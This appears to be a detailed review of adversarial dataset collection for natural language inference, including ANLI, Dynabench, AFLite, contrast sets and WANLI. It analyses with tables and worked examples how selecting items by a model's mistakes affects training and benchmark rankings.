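The verified error rate fell by more than half after the first round. It rose slightly in the third round, when the team added new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.9%. Nie and colleagues pointed out in a conference talk that the unverified error rate on Wikipedia passages had halved over the three rounds.

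This is good evidence that the later target models were harder to fool, but weaker evidence that adversarial training data was the reason. Between the first two rounds, the team also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, added FEVER to the training data and began switching between copies of the model. The rise in the mean number of tries is even harder to interpret, because the limit on tries went from five to ten at the same time.

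Human verifiers confirmed about 62% of the pairs that fooled BERT in the first round, but only about 49% of those that fooled the models in each of the next two. When a model makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of its disagreements with the writer comes from the writer's label being wrong or debatable. Without verification, about half of the test items in the later rounds would have had such labels.

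Over the three rounds, workers spent an average of 283 seconds for each verified pair, about four times as long as professional annotators had needed with the MultiNLI method. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary collection is probably cheaper, but note that its pairs also need checking and that failed attempts are still useful for training.

### Why the target models scored below chance

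The table gives accuracy on the ANLI test sets, on the part of those sets that the exclusive workers wrote, and on MultiNLI's matched development set. "Everything" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All ANLI | Exclusive workers | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI (target of round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 86.7% |
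| BERT, everything | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 49.3% | 44.2% | 86.0% |
| XLNet, everything | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 55.1% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 31.1% | 31.4% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (target of round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 35.8% | 36.8% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (target of round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 43.7% | 41.4% | 91.0% |
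| RoBERTa, everything | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 53.7% | 49.7% | 91.0% |

BERT scored zero on the first round because the team chose only test pairs that this BERT model got wrong, so the score does not measure BERT's ability. The RoBERTa targets could score above zero because only the copy in use had to get each pair wrong. If the copies had made unrelated mistakes, each would have got most of the others' items right. Instead they scored about 20%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so they must have shared most of their weaknesses.

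The same selection affects comparisons between models. RoBERTa beats BERT by about five points on MultiNLI, but when both are trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT does better on the second and third rounds of ANLI. Nie and colleagues conclude that the models have different weaknesses. That is probably true, but the comparison is also biased against RoBERTa, because these two test sets exclude pairs that the RoBERTa target labelled correctly but not pairs that BERT would have labelled correctly. These rounds are therefore a poor test of whether RoBERTa is better than a model from another family.

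Scores fell from round to round for all three models trained on all the data, which supports the team's view that the rounds became harder. RoBERTa's score dropped 25 points between the first two rounds, but this exaggerates the increase in difficulty because workers in the first round were trying to fool BERT. BERT's score dropped nine points, which probably understates the increase because the first round consists of examples that an earlier BERT model got wrong.

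The team calls the difference on the exclusive workers' pairs "negligible" and concludes that its models did not rely too much on writing styles. But in the table, the three models trained on everything scored 3.1 to 5.1 points lower on these pairs than on the whole test, while the two models never trained on ANLI scored about the same on both. One would expect this pattern if models learn some of the writers' habits by training on ANLI. Sampling error could explain part of the gap, but the whole test includes the exclusive pairs, so the comparison also understates the difference between those pairs and the rest.

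### Whether RoBERTa used the premise

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone.

| RoBERTa | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, trained on everything | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on everything | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |

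A hypothesis-only model trained on the older datasets did no better than guessing on ANLI, so those datasets' annotation artefacts were of no use there. This is partly because ANLI's pairs were selected for fooling a target model, and a pair was less likely to fool it when a familiar cue pointed to the right label.

ANLI has artefacts of its own, however. After training on all the data, the hypothesis-only model scored 9 to 16 points above chance. The team describes a similar result, from a model trained only on ANLI, as "slightly above chance", which seems to understate the first-round result. People's ordinary habits of phrasing, such as using more negation in contradictions, may remain in the dataset.

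More surprisingly, giving RoBERTa the premise raised its accuracy by 24 points in the first round, but only 2.6 in the second and 1.6 in the third. With test sets of this size and accuracy near 50%, sampling error could plausibly explain a difference of less than about four points between two published scores. So on the last two rounds, a full RoBERTa model was not clearly better than one without access to the premise.

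The best models could not beat a hypothesis-only model on ANLI's test sets. Nie and colleagues thought the test pairs might be very hard or the training pairs might be poor. To check the training pairs, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and evaluated it on MultiNLI. It scored 86.3%, about the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as many pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the training data was good and that the models failed because the test sets were "so difficult".

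The experiment shows that ANLI's training set teaches a model to do ordinary NLI. But comparing RoBERTa with BERT makes the training data look better than it is, since RoBERTa scores 90.8% when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The two explanations also omit a third, that the team selected the pairs in these rounds because RoBERTa got them wrong, and such pairs aren't necessarily hard for other models. This selection lowered the full model's score much more directly than the hypothesis-only model's, because the hypothesis-only model is less similar to RoBERTa.

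Later results favour this third explanation. Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2022), fine-tuned five models on the same datasets and tested them on ANLI's development sets. RoBERTa scored 74%, 51% and 46% on the three rounds, while ALBERT scored 76%, 57% and 57%. ALBERT led by two points on the round written against BERT, but by six and eleven on the rounds written against RoBERTa. Its scores on those two rounds are also more than ten points above the hypothesis-only scores on the test sets.

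In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* (2023), Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, a larger model than RoBERTa, on a third of the ANLI training data and a third of SNLI. It scored 74.9%, 58.9% and 57.9% on the three rounds. When they trained it to write an explanation along with each label, it scored 81.8%, 72.5% and 74.8%. So the later rounds were hard for the models of 2019, but models could use the premise to solve many more of the pairs than RoBERTa did.

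### What the training pairs taught

To test whether ANLI was also useful as training data, Nie and colleagues compared it with equal amounts of SNLI and MultiNLI data. They first trained RoBERTa on a sample of SNLI and MultiNLI plus either the ANLI training set or the same number of additional SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. In a second comparison, they replaced part of the full SNLI and MultiNLI training data with ANLI. The scores below are for the development sets.

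| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of SNLI and MultiNLI, plus more of the same | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| Same sample, plus ANLI | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| All of SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Part of SNLI and MultiNLI replaced with ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

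Training on ANLI raised accuracy on its own three rounds by 9 to 28 points but changed accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI by half a point at most, which is within sampling error. The team concluded that adversarial pairs are more "data efficient" and also improve performance on the older datasets. The first claim holds if the aim is to do well on ANLI without losing accuracy elsewhere, but these figures don't support the second. Other researchers soon tested more directly whether adversarial collection produces better training data.

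The team also compared equal amounts of different kinds of ANLI pairs as training data. Pairs that had fooled the model and passed verification were much more useful than unverified ones, especially in the later rounds. The low confirmation rates may explain this, since many unverified pairs probably had the wrong label.

On the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on numbers from 62.1% to 80.6% and on matched antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. The paper also lists negation and word overlap as improved, but RoBERTa's score on matched pairs rose by only 0.3 points on negation and fell by 0.5 on word overlap. Even the gain on numbers is hard to interpret, because the team tuned its models on each stress test's development set, and Liu and colleagues had shown that three rules involving no arithmetic could label 82% of the number test correctly.

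### The inferences that fooled the models

Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 development pairs from each round with the kinds of inference they required, allowing several tags per pair. Reasoning from outside facts was the most common type in every round, at 53% to 63% of pairs. In the first round, 38% of pairs required reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, compared with 32% in the second.

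The paper gives inconsistent figures for the third round. Its table lists 10% for numbers and 27% for word meanings, while the text lists 17% and 31%. The averages in the table fit 10% for numbers and 31% for word meanings, so neither set of figures seems entirely right. In both sets, the share of pairs about numbers falls and the share about word meanings rises.

Williams and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 3,200 development pairs, using 40 detailed tags. One linguist spent several hundred hours on the work and tagged each pair only with what a person would need to reach the gold label.

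| Type of inference | Example of what it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | working out an age from a date of birth | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | word meanings, negation, comparison, "and" and "or" | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | what a pronoun or name refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | wordplay, changed word order, what a speaker implies | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
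| Reasoning | outside facts, or how plausible something is | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

A second expert tagged 300 of the pairs. The two experts agreed 89% of the time on whether a pair was numerical, but only 59% of the time on reasoning, where chance agreement would be about 50%. The figures for numerical pairs are therefore much more reliable than those for reasoning.

Williams and colleagues suggest that numerical pairs may have become slightly less common in the second round because the new model had learned to handle numbers and workers had moved on to other tricks. The procedure was designed to produce this kind of shift. A change in the passages explains the third-round drop more simply. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and 39.7% of Wikipedia pairs were numerical, compared with 17.2% of news pairs and 3.5% of fiction pairs.

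These figures imply that about 873 of the 2,200 Wikipedia pairs across the three rounds were numerical. The first two rounds account for 793 of those, which leaves about 80 of the third round's 200 Wikipedia pairs, or 40%. Workers therefore relied on numbers as much in the last round as in the first when writing about the same kind of text. The rise in basic inferences is better evidence that workers adapted to the model, because about ten points of it came between the first two rounds, which both used Wikipedia.

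Williams and colleagues describe the tricky pairs as the hardest for all models. Their averages support this only for ALBERT, which gave the correct label a mean probability of 0.56 on tricky pairs and 0.61 to 0.64 on the other four types. RoBERTa and two of the other models did slightly worse on reference pairs. Williams and colleagues had ranked reference pairs as hardest in an earlier version of the study (2020), which tested different models. The differences are small, but all five models in the later version did best on numerical pairs.

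The linguist disagreed with the gold label on only 2% to 3% of the pairs, so outright labeling errors can explain little of the models' low scores. However, some labels are correct only under a particular standard of inference. In one pair from the third round, the premise is that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The model predicted entailment, which is correct in strict logic. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, because people who say "some" usually mean "not all".

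### A moving target and three fixed test sets

Nie and colleagues presented ANLI as a response to how quickly benchmarks saturate. By their account, models took about 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet (labelled photos), while GLUE needed a successor soon after BERT appeared. They wrote that their collection method could produce a moving target, "rather than a static benchmark that will quickly saturate".

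That claim is about the procedure. As long as people can still fool the best model, researchers can collect another round to keep up with the models. The three published rounds, however, are a static benchmark with fixed pairs and labels, like SNLI or GLUE. The team claimed less for them, saying that it had designed the dataset to "last longer" and that if the dataset saturated quickly, "we will always be able to collect a new round." Dynabench, a platform for this kind of continuing collection, followed in September 2020.

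Some of the fixed labels also depend on when the workers wrote the pairs. One second-round premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The worker wrote the hypothesis, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", in 2019, so the gold label is entailment. By 2026 the films were 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current date would answer contradiction and be marked wrong.

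## 2020 to 2022: tests of whether adversarial collection works

Adversarial collection could help train models, test them, or both. Models may learn more from examples that fooled an earlier model than from ordinary ones. A test made of such examples may stay hard for longer, but it may also be unfair to the model that the writers were trying to fool. ANLI used the method for both purposes, and its results did not settle whether it works for either. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups studied each use separately.

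### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described a website that turned ANLI's procedure into a permanent platform. The site opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. It was meant to measure progress by how often people can fool the best models, as well as by scores on fixed tests.

The NLI task started with ANLI's three rounds, and the team then began a fourth. The new round used a wider range of Wikipedia articles and two target models with different architectures, so that the examples would not depend too much on one model's weaknesses. By April 2021 the task had 170,294 examples. ANLI accounts for 169,265 of these, so the fourth round had apparently added only about 1,000. The paper also gives a verified error rate of 33% for the task. The rates for ANLI's rounds were 8% to 18%, so the 33% probably doesn't describe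 all four rounds.

Other researchers extended the platform. When a benchmark keeps changing, it is hard to compare new models with old ones that were never tested on the new data. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload their models instead of the models' answers, so that the platform can run old models on new data. *Dynatask* (2022) added a framework for setting up new tasks.

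### A randomised experiment in question answering

ANLI's passages and workers differed from those of SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing the datasets can't isolate the effect of having a model to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed such differences with an experiment. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions without seeing a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those with a model to fool earned another 15 cents for each success, which could double their pay.

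For the comparison involving BERT, the team made three training sets of 11,330 questions each, with the same number of questions about each passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of everything the same workers had written, including failed attempts. The third was a random sample of questions from the workers who saw no model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the expected answer after training on each set. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

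| Test | Written without a model | Written to fool BERT, random sample | Written to fool BERT, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions against RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial questions against BERT | 20.0% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| DROP (itself adversarial) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Average of DROP, SQuAD, NewsQA and nine other datasets | 43.9% | 42.6% | 38.0% |

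Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests, including one that other researchers had built against a different model, but worsened results on most of the other datasets. When the team trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the 12 datasets, by more than ten points on six of them.

Most of the drop in RoBERTa's average score came from discarding the failed attempts. Training on the random adversarial sample lowered the score by 1.3 points, and training on the successes alone lowered it by 5.9. This may be because the successes gave a model fewer chances to learn ordinary skills such as finding dates. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions asked "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 among the successes. BERT was probably good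 at finding dates, so workers moved on to other kinds of question, and keeping only the successes removed many of the date questions they still wrote.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, whereas ANLI relied on repeated rounds to expose new weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds of NLI collection, each taking about a day. To make this feasible, they used only two labels and ten premises, each a paragraph from a book on Project Gutenberg.

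Separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, and with a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. The team kept a hypothesis if three verifiers agreed on its label, or four out of five after a disagreement, whether or not it had fooled the model.

Eight researchers, three of them from the team, wrote the main test, which had about 980 hypotheses on the same ten passages. They were not trying to fool a model, so the test's design did not favour the adversarial data. After all 20 rounds, RoBERTa trained on the data written to fool the updated model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than when trained on the data written without a model, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. Individual crowdworkers scored 93.2%.

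| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified hypotheses | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The adversarial hypotheses were longer, more varied in vocabulary and harder to label without the premise. ALBERT, which had not served as a target, also scored highest with data from the updated model, 2.7 points above its score with the ordinary data. That lead is less certain, because sampling error could explain a gap of about three points between two published scores on a test of this size.

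Models trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds, but then their accuracy levelled off while the accuracy of models trained on adversarial data kept rising. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much to collect. Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still worth the money, because a small number of them eventually raised accuracy more than a large number of ordinary ones.

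### Why the two studies disagree

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of rounds. Their results partly support this, since they too would have concluded that ordinary data was better if they had stopped after four rounds. But after 20 rounds, data written against the fixed model also beat the ordinary data, so updating the model can explain only part of the benefit.

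The amount of data per passage may matter more. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions for each passage in the BERT comparison, while Wallace and colleagues had about 700 hypotheses. With only three questions, a shift towards unusual ones leaves the usual ones uncovered. When there are 700 hypotheses, writers who don't see a model probably start to repeat themselves, while those trying to fool one have a reason to look for something new. Wallace and colleagues also kept the failed attempts to fool the model, and keeping them had made adversarial data less harmful in the question-answering study.

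Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on 12 datasets from other sources, whereas the gain in the NLI study was on new hypotheses about the passages used in training. Wallace and colleagues' models got similar results on HANS and MultiNLI with all three kinds of training data, and did no better than the model they had started from. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. A model can learn more about a small set of texts from many rounds of adversarial data, but neither study found a general improvement on unfamiliar texts.

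### Testing models on another model's mistakes

Even if adversarial examples were ideal for training, they could still make a poor test. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl set out four requirements for a benchmark:

- A model that does well on it should be good at the task in general, at least for the kind of text it covers.
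- Its labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- It should be large or hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
- It should not reward models for harmful social biases.

They thought no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four requirements. They agreed with Dynabench's makers that the usual benchmarks were failing, but argued that collecting a model's mistakes was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to fix them. Their main objection concerns the first requirement. If the target model already handles negation well, for example, it will get few examples about negation wrong, so the test will hardly cover negation and another model could be bad at it but lose almost no points.

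This can distort a ranking. Suppose writers produce 1,000 valid items, and models A and B each get 800 right. Both miss the same 100 items, and each misses another 100 that the other gets right. Model C gets 700 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to those of A and B, so it gets about 70% right on any group of items selected based on A's or B's mistakes.

| Model | All 1,000 items | The 200 that A got wrong | The 200 that B got wrong | The 300 that A or B got wrong |
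|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A and B are equally good, but B leads by 50 points if A was the adversary and trails by 50 if B was. In general, B's score on a test made from A's mistakes is

1 − (mistakes that A and B share) / (all of A's mistakes),

which here is 1 − 100/200. The score depends on how much B resembles A as well as on how good B is.

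C is the worst of the three models but ranks first on every adversarial test. Bowman and Dahl warn that such tests encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better", for instance by avoiding the adversary's pre-training text. The example exaggerates the danger, because real models tend to fail on many of the same hard items. Using a program that selects items, rather than people who write them, makes it much cheaper to study how far adversarial tests distort rankings in practice.

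### From SWAG to AFLite

Rowan Zellers and colleagues had used automatic selection to build SWAG (2018), a multiple-choice test of common sense. A language model wrote wrong answers, and a program kept replacing them until a second model could no longer easily tell them from the right one. A stronger model could still tell them apart, and for HellaSwag (2019) they repeated the procedure with better models. Other drawbacks are that the method requires a way to generate new answers and repeated training of the second model, and that a model may learn to recognise machine-written text instead of judging whether an answer makes sense.

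*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a cheaper method that only removes items from an existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of the training data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every other pair into a list of numbers.
2. They split these pairs at random many times. Each time, they trained a simple linear classifier on one part and had it label the rest.
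3. They gave each pair a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. They removed the most predictable pairs, provided their scores were above a threshold, and repeated the process on the remainder.

AFLite removes a pair as too easy if a simple classifier trained on other pairs can label it correctly, so nobody has to specify which artefacts to look for. The team then trained and tested models on the remaining pairs.

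| | Original SNLI | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Individual annotators | 88.1% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above the annotators to 15.2 points below them. The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on ordinary SNLI after training on a random 92,000 pairs. Le Bras and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the original scores were inflated. But part of the drop comes from removing items that were easy for RoBERTa, as in the example with models A and B. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on data filtered with BERT, but by only 5.6 on data filtered with RoBERTa. The annotators' ten-point drop also suggests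 that AFLite removed many pairs that were simply clear.

AFLite did quite well as a way of choosing training data. The team trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs, a third of SNLI. Compared with training on all of SNLI, this raised accuracy on HANS's non-entailed items from 88% to 94% for lexical overlap and from 28% to 46% for subsequences. Results on GLUE's diagnostic set and the stress tests changed little.

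### Eighteen adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to test how much the choice of adversary matters. They filtered the evaluation items of MultiNLI, SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions, but not the tested models' training data. They repeated this with each of 18 pre-trained models as the adversary, then ranked all 18 on each filtered set.

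Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for every model, as the method's supporters would hope. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, had filtered it. However, the rankings changed with the adversary, and the models used as adversaries dropped the most. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, nearly every model fell several places on the set it had filtered, and none rose.

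Some of the instability is probably noise. With the strongest adversaries, the models' scores on the two NLI datasets ranged only from about 35% to 45%, so a few more correct answers can move a model several places in the ranking. But noise alone would raise about as many models as it lowered, so it can't explain why the adversaries consistently fell.

Stronger adversaries also left items on which the original annotators had agreed less. These items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy does not distinguish between those cases. A test meant to separate the best models may therefore rank them by their answers to the most disputed items, which is a problem for Bowman and Dahl's second requirement.

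Phang and colleagues also tested the models on ANLI after training them on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, the target in those rounds, scored well below chance. This fits the filtering results, but the team notes that it is weaker evidence because ANLI had only two target models. They recommend testing many different models and not using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a dataset is.

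### Replies from the defenders

Kiela and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections in the Dynabench paper. They proposed using many different models as adversaries, which is why their fourth NLI round used two architectures. In the example above, a test made from the mistakes of both A and B scores the two equally, but C, which wasn't used as an adversary, still comes first. Kiela and colleagues concede that no set of adversaries can represent future models. They assume that current models, taken together, are good enough for their mistakes to lie close to the really difficult cases. Phang and colleagues agree that mixing adversaries should make a test fairer, but point out that it would still select the items on which annotators disagree.

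Human verification is meant to catch wrong labels, which can make a model's correct answer look like a failure. ANLI's later rounds showed that verification is necessary, but it can't restore the examples that adversarial selection leaves out, because verifiers see only the items that fooled a model.

The defenders also argue that if a new model is bad at something its predecessor did well, people will find the weakness in the next round. Kiela and colleagues would keep the earlier rounds and good static tests, perhaps giving more weight to recent data, so that models can't improve on new items by getting worse at old ones. This is a reasonable answer for a benchmark that keeps adding rounds, but not for ANLI, which has three fixed rounds.

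Their most basic reply is that average performance is the wrong thing to measure. A system that deals with the public needs to cope with the worst cases, and people trying to fool it will find those faster than random sampling would. This is a good reason to use adversarial testing to find faults, but it does not follow that the faults found in one model are a fair way to rank others.

Bowman and Dahl suggest an adversarial competition, which avoids much of the problem. People try to fool each of several systems, and each system is scored on how hard it is to fool. If the 1,000 items in the example were attempts against each model in turn, A and B would each fail on 20% of them and C on 30%, which is the right order. Organisers would have to assign writers to systems at random, because some people are much better at fooling models than others.

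According to Kiela and colleagues, a checked example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI, which was collected adversarially. They say the price is likely to rise as models become harder to fool, but argue that adversarial collection would be a bargain if the benchmarks lasted longer.

### Edits that change the answer

Another way to make a harder test is to edit existing items slightly so that the right answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a dataset's builders make these edits themselves. In one example, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. Nearly all the other words stay the same, so a model that relies on them will give the old answer,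 which is now wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger later used the same idea to rewrite SNLI's premises.

A contrast set is a group of such edits around one original item. Gardner and colleagues measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. This is a strict standard. If a model independently had a 90% chance of getting each item right, it would get all the items in a set of four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

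The team wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. The writers did not try to fool a particular model, so that the items would not be tied to that model's weaknesses. One person could write roughly 1,000 items in about a week. Like challenge sets, though, contrast sets reveal only the weaknesses that their writers think to test.

Training on edited examples has had mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, models generalised better after training on texts that crowdworkers had edited to change the label. Kiela and colleagues cite a 2020 study by William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman that found no such benefit for SNLI. Edited examples, like adversarial ones, can expose a model's weaknesses without necessarily being the best training data for fixing them.

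### WANLI: written by GPT-3, checked by people

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, reversed the roles in ANLI. A language model wrote the pairs, and people judged them. The method has four stages:

1. Find MultiNLI pairs on which RoBERTa's confidence in the right label varied most during training. Group each with the four most similar pairs that have the same label, as measured by RoBERTa's internal representations.
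2. Show each group of five to GPT-3 and ask for more pairs like them.
3. Keep the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa seems least settled.
4. Have two crowdworkers label each pair, with the option to revise or discard it.

One group included a MultiNLI pair about a 5% chance that a part has no defects and a 95% chance that it has a defect. GPT-3 copied the pattern of reasoning with a new subject, producing "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

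The third stage needs a measure of uncertainty for pairs that have no label yet. The team saved a copy of RoBERTa after each pass e through its training data, and calculated

σ = max over labels y of the standard deviation, across e, of pₑ(y),

where pₑ(y) is the probability that copy e gives to label y for the new pair. A high value means that the model kept changing its mind about at least one label.

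The resulting dataset has 107,885 pairs. Workers revised fewer than 4% of them, so GPT-3 wrote nearly all the text. The team then compared training sets by fine-tuning RoBERTa on each. BIG-Bench NLI in the table combines four inference tasks from a large collection of tests for language models.

| RoBERTa's training data | Training pairs | GLUE diagnostic set | HANS | BIG-Bench NLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
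| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 68.5% | 78.1% | 64.7% | 32.4% |
| MultiNLI, partly replaced with ANLI | 393,000 | 67.8% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 54.6% |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 65.7% | 80.6% | 77.1% | 55.2% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 41.1% |

These results favor adversarial training data more than the question-answering study did. Models trained on ANLI scored 12 points higher on BIG-Bench NLI than models trained on MultiNLI, with fewer than half as many pairs. ANLI's lead on HANS means little because HANS scores vary so much between runs, and its deficit on the diagnostic set is within sampling error. But WANLI did better than ANLI on every test in the table except ANLI's own, and better than MultiNLI on all eight outside tests tried. Good training examples evidently don't require people to spend several minutes trying to fool a model.

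It is less clear which part of the method produced the gain. Liu and colleagues could not afford to build versions without each stage, so it might come from the variety of GPT-3's output, the choice of difficult patterns or the filter. WANLI also has artefacts. With the labels balanced, a simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on an equal amount of MultiNLI and 33% for guessing. The words that predict a label are mostly new ones, such as "second" and "was", with no obvious connection to any label. Because the filter selected pairs by RoBERTa's uncertainty, WANLI's own test set may be harder for RoBERTa than for an equally good model of another kind.

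## 2019 to 2024: disagreement among annotators and the ceiling on scores

Phang and colleagues had found that when a stronger model filters a test, the items that remain are ones on which annotators agreed less. Even a perfect reader loses points on such items. Suppose 60% of people would label a pair neutral and 40% would label it entailment. If the gold label is the majority of five people's labels, it will be neutral with probability

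Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.68.

A model that knew exactly how people read the pair could do no better than answer neutral, so its expected accuracy on such pairs is 68%. If people split 90 to 10, its expected accuracy is 99%. A model can beat this ceiling only by learning the habits of the particular people who labelled the data. The ceiling for a whole benchmark depends on how many of its items divide people, which researchers began to measure in 2019.

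### More raters and more context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including RTE-2, SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people to judge each pair. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After the team removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

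The team tested whether disagreement was only noise, in which case the judgements on a pair would cluster around one value, with a wider spread for harder pairs. They fitted a single bell curve to most of the judgements on each pair, then a mixture of curves, and checked which better predicted the ten they had held back. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, and the mixtures generally predicted the held-back judgements at least as well as the single curves. On one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

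Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree only because they imagine different contexts for an isolated sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word with a related one, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Raters saw only the two words, the two sentences, or the sentences with the whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of their judgements rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Some of this increase may be due to carelessness, since long texts are tiring. But carelessness would not produce separate clusters, and the mixtures' advantage over the single curves roughly doubled between words and sentences, then stayed level. Context did not reduce disagreement in this experiment, but whether it increased disagreement is less clear.

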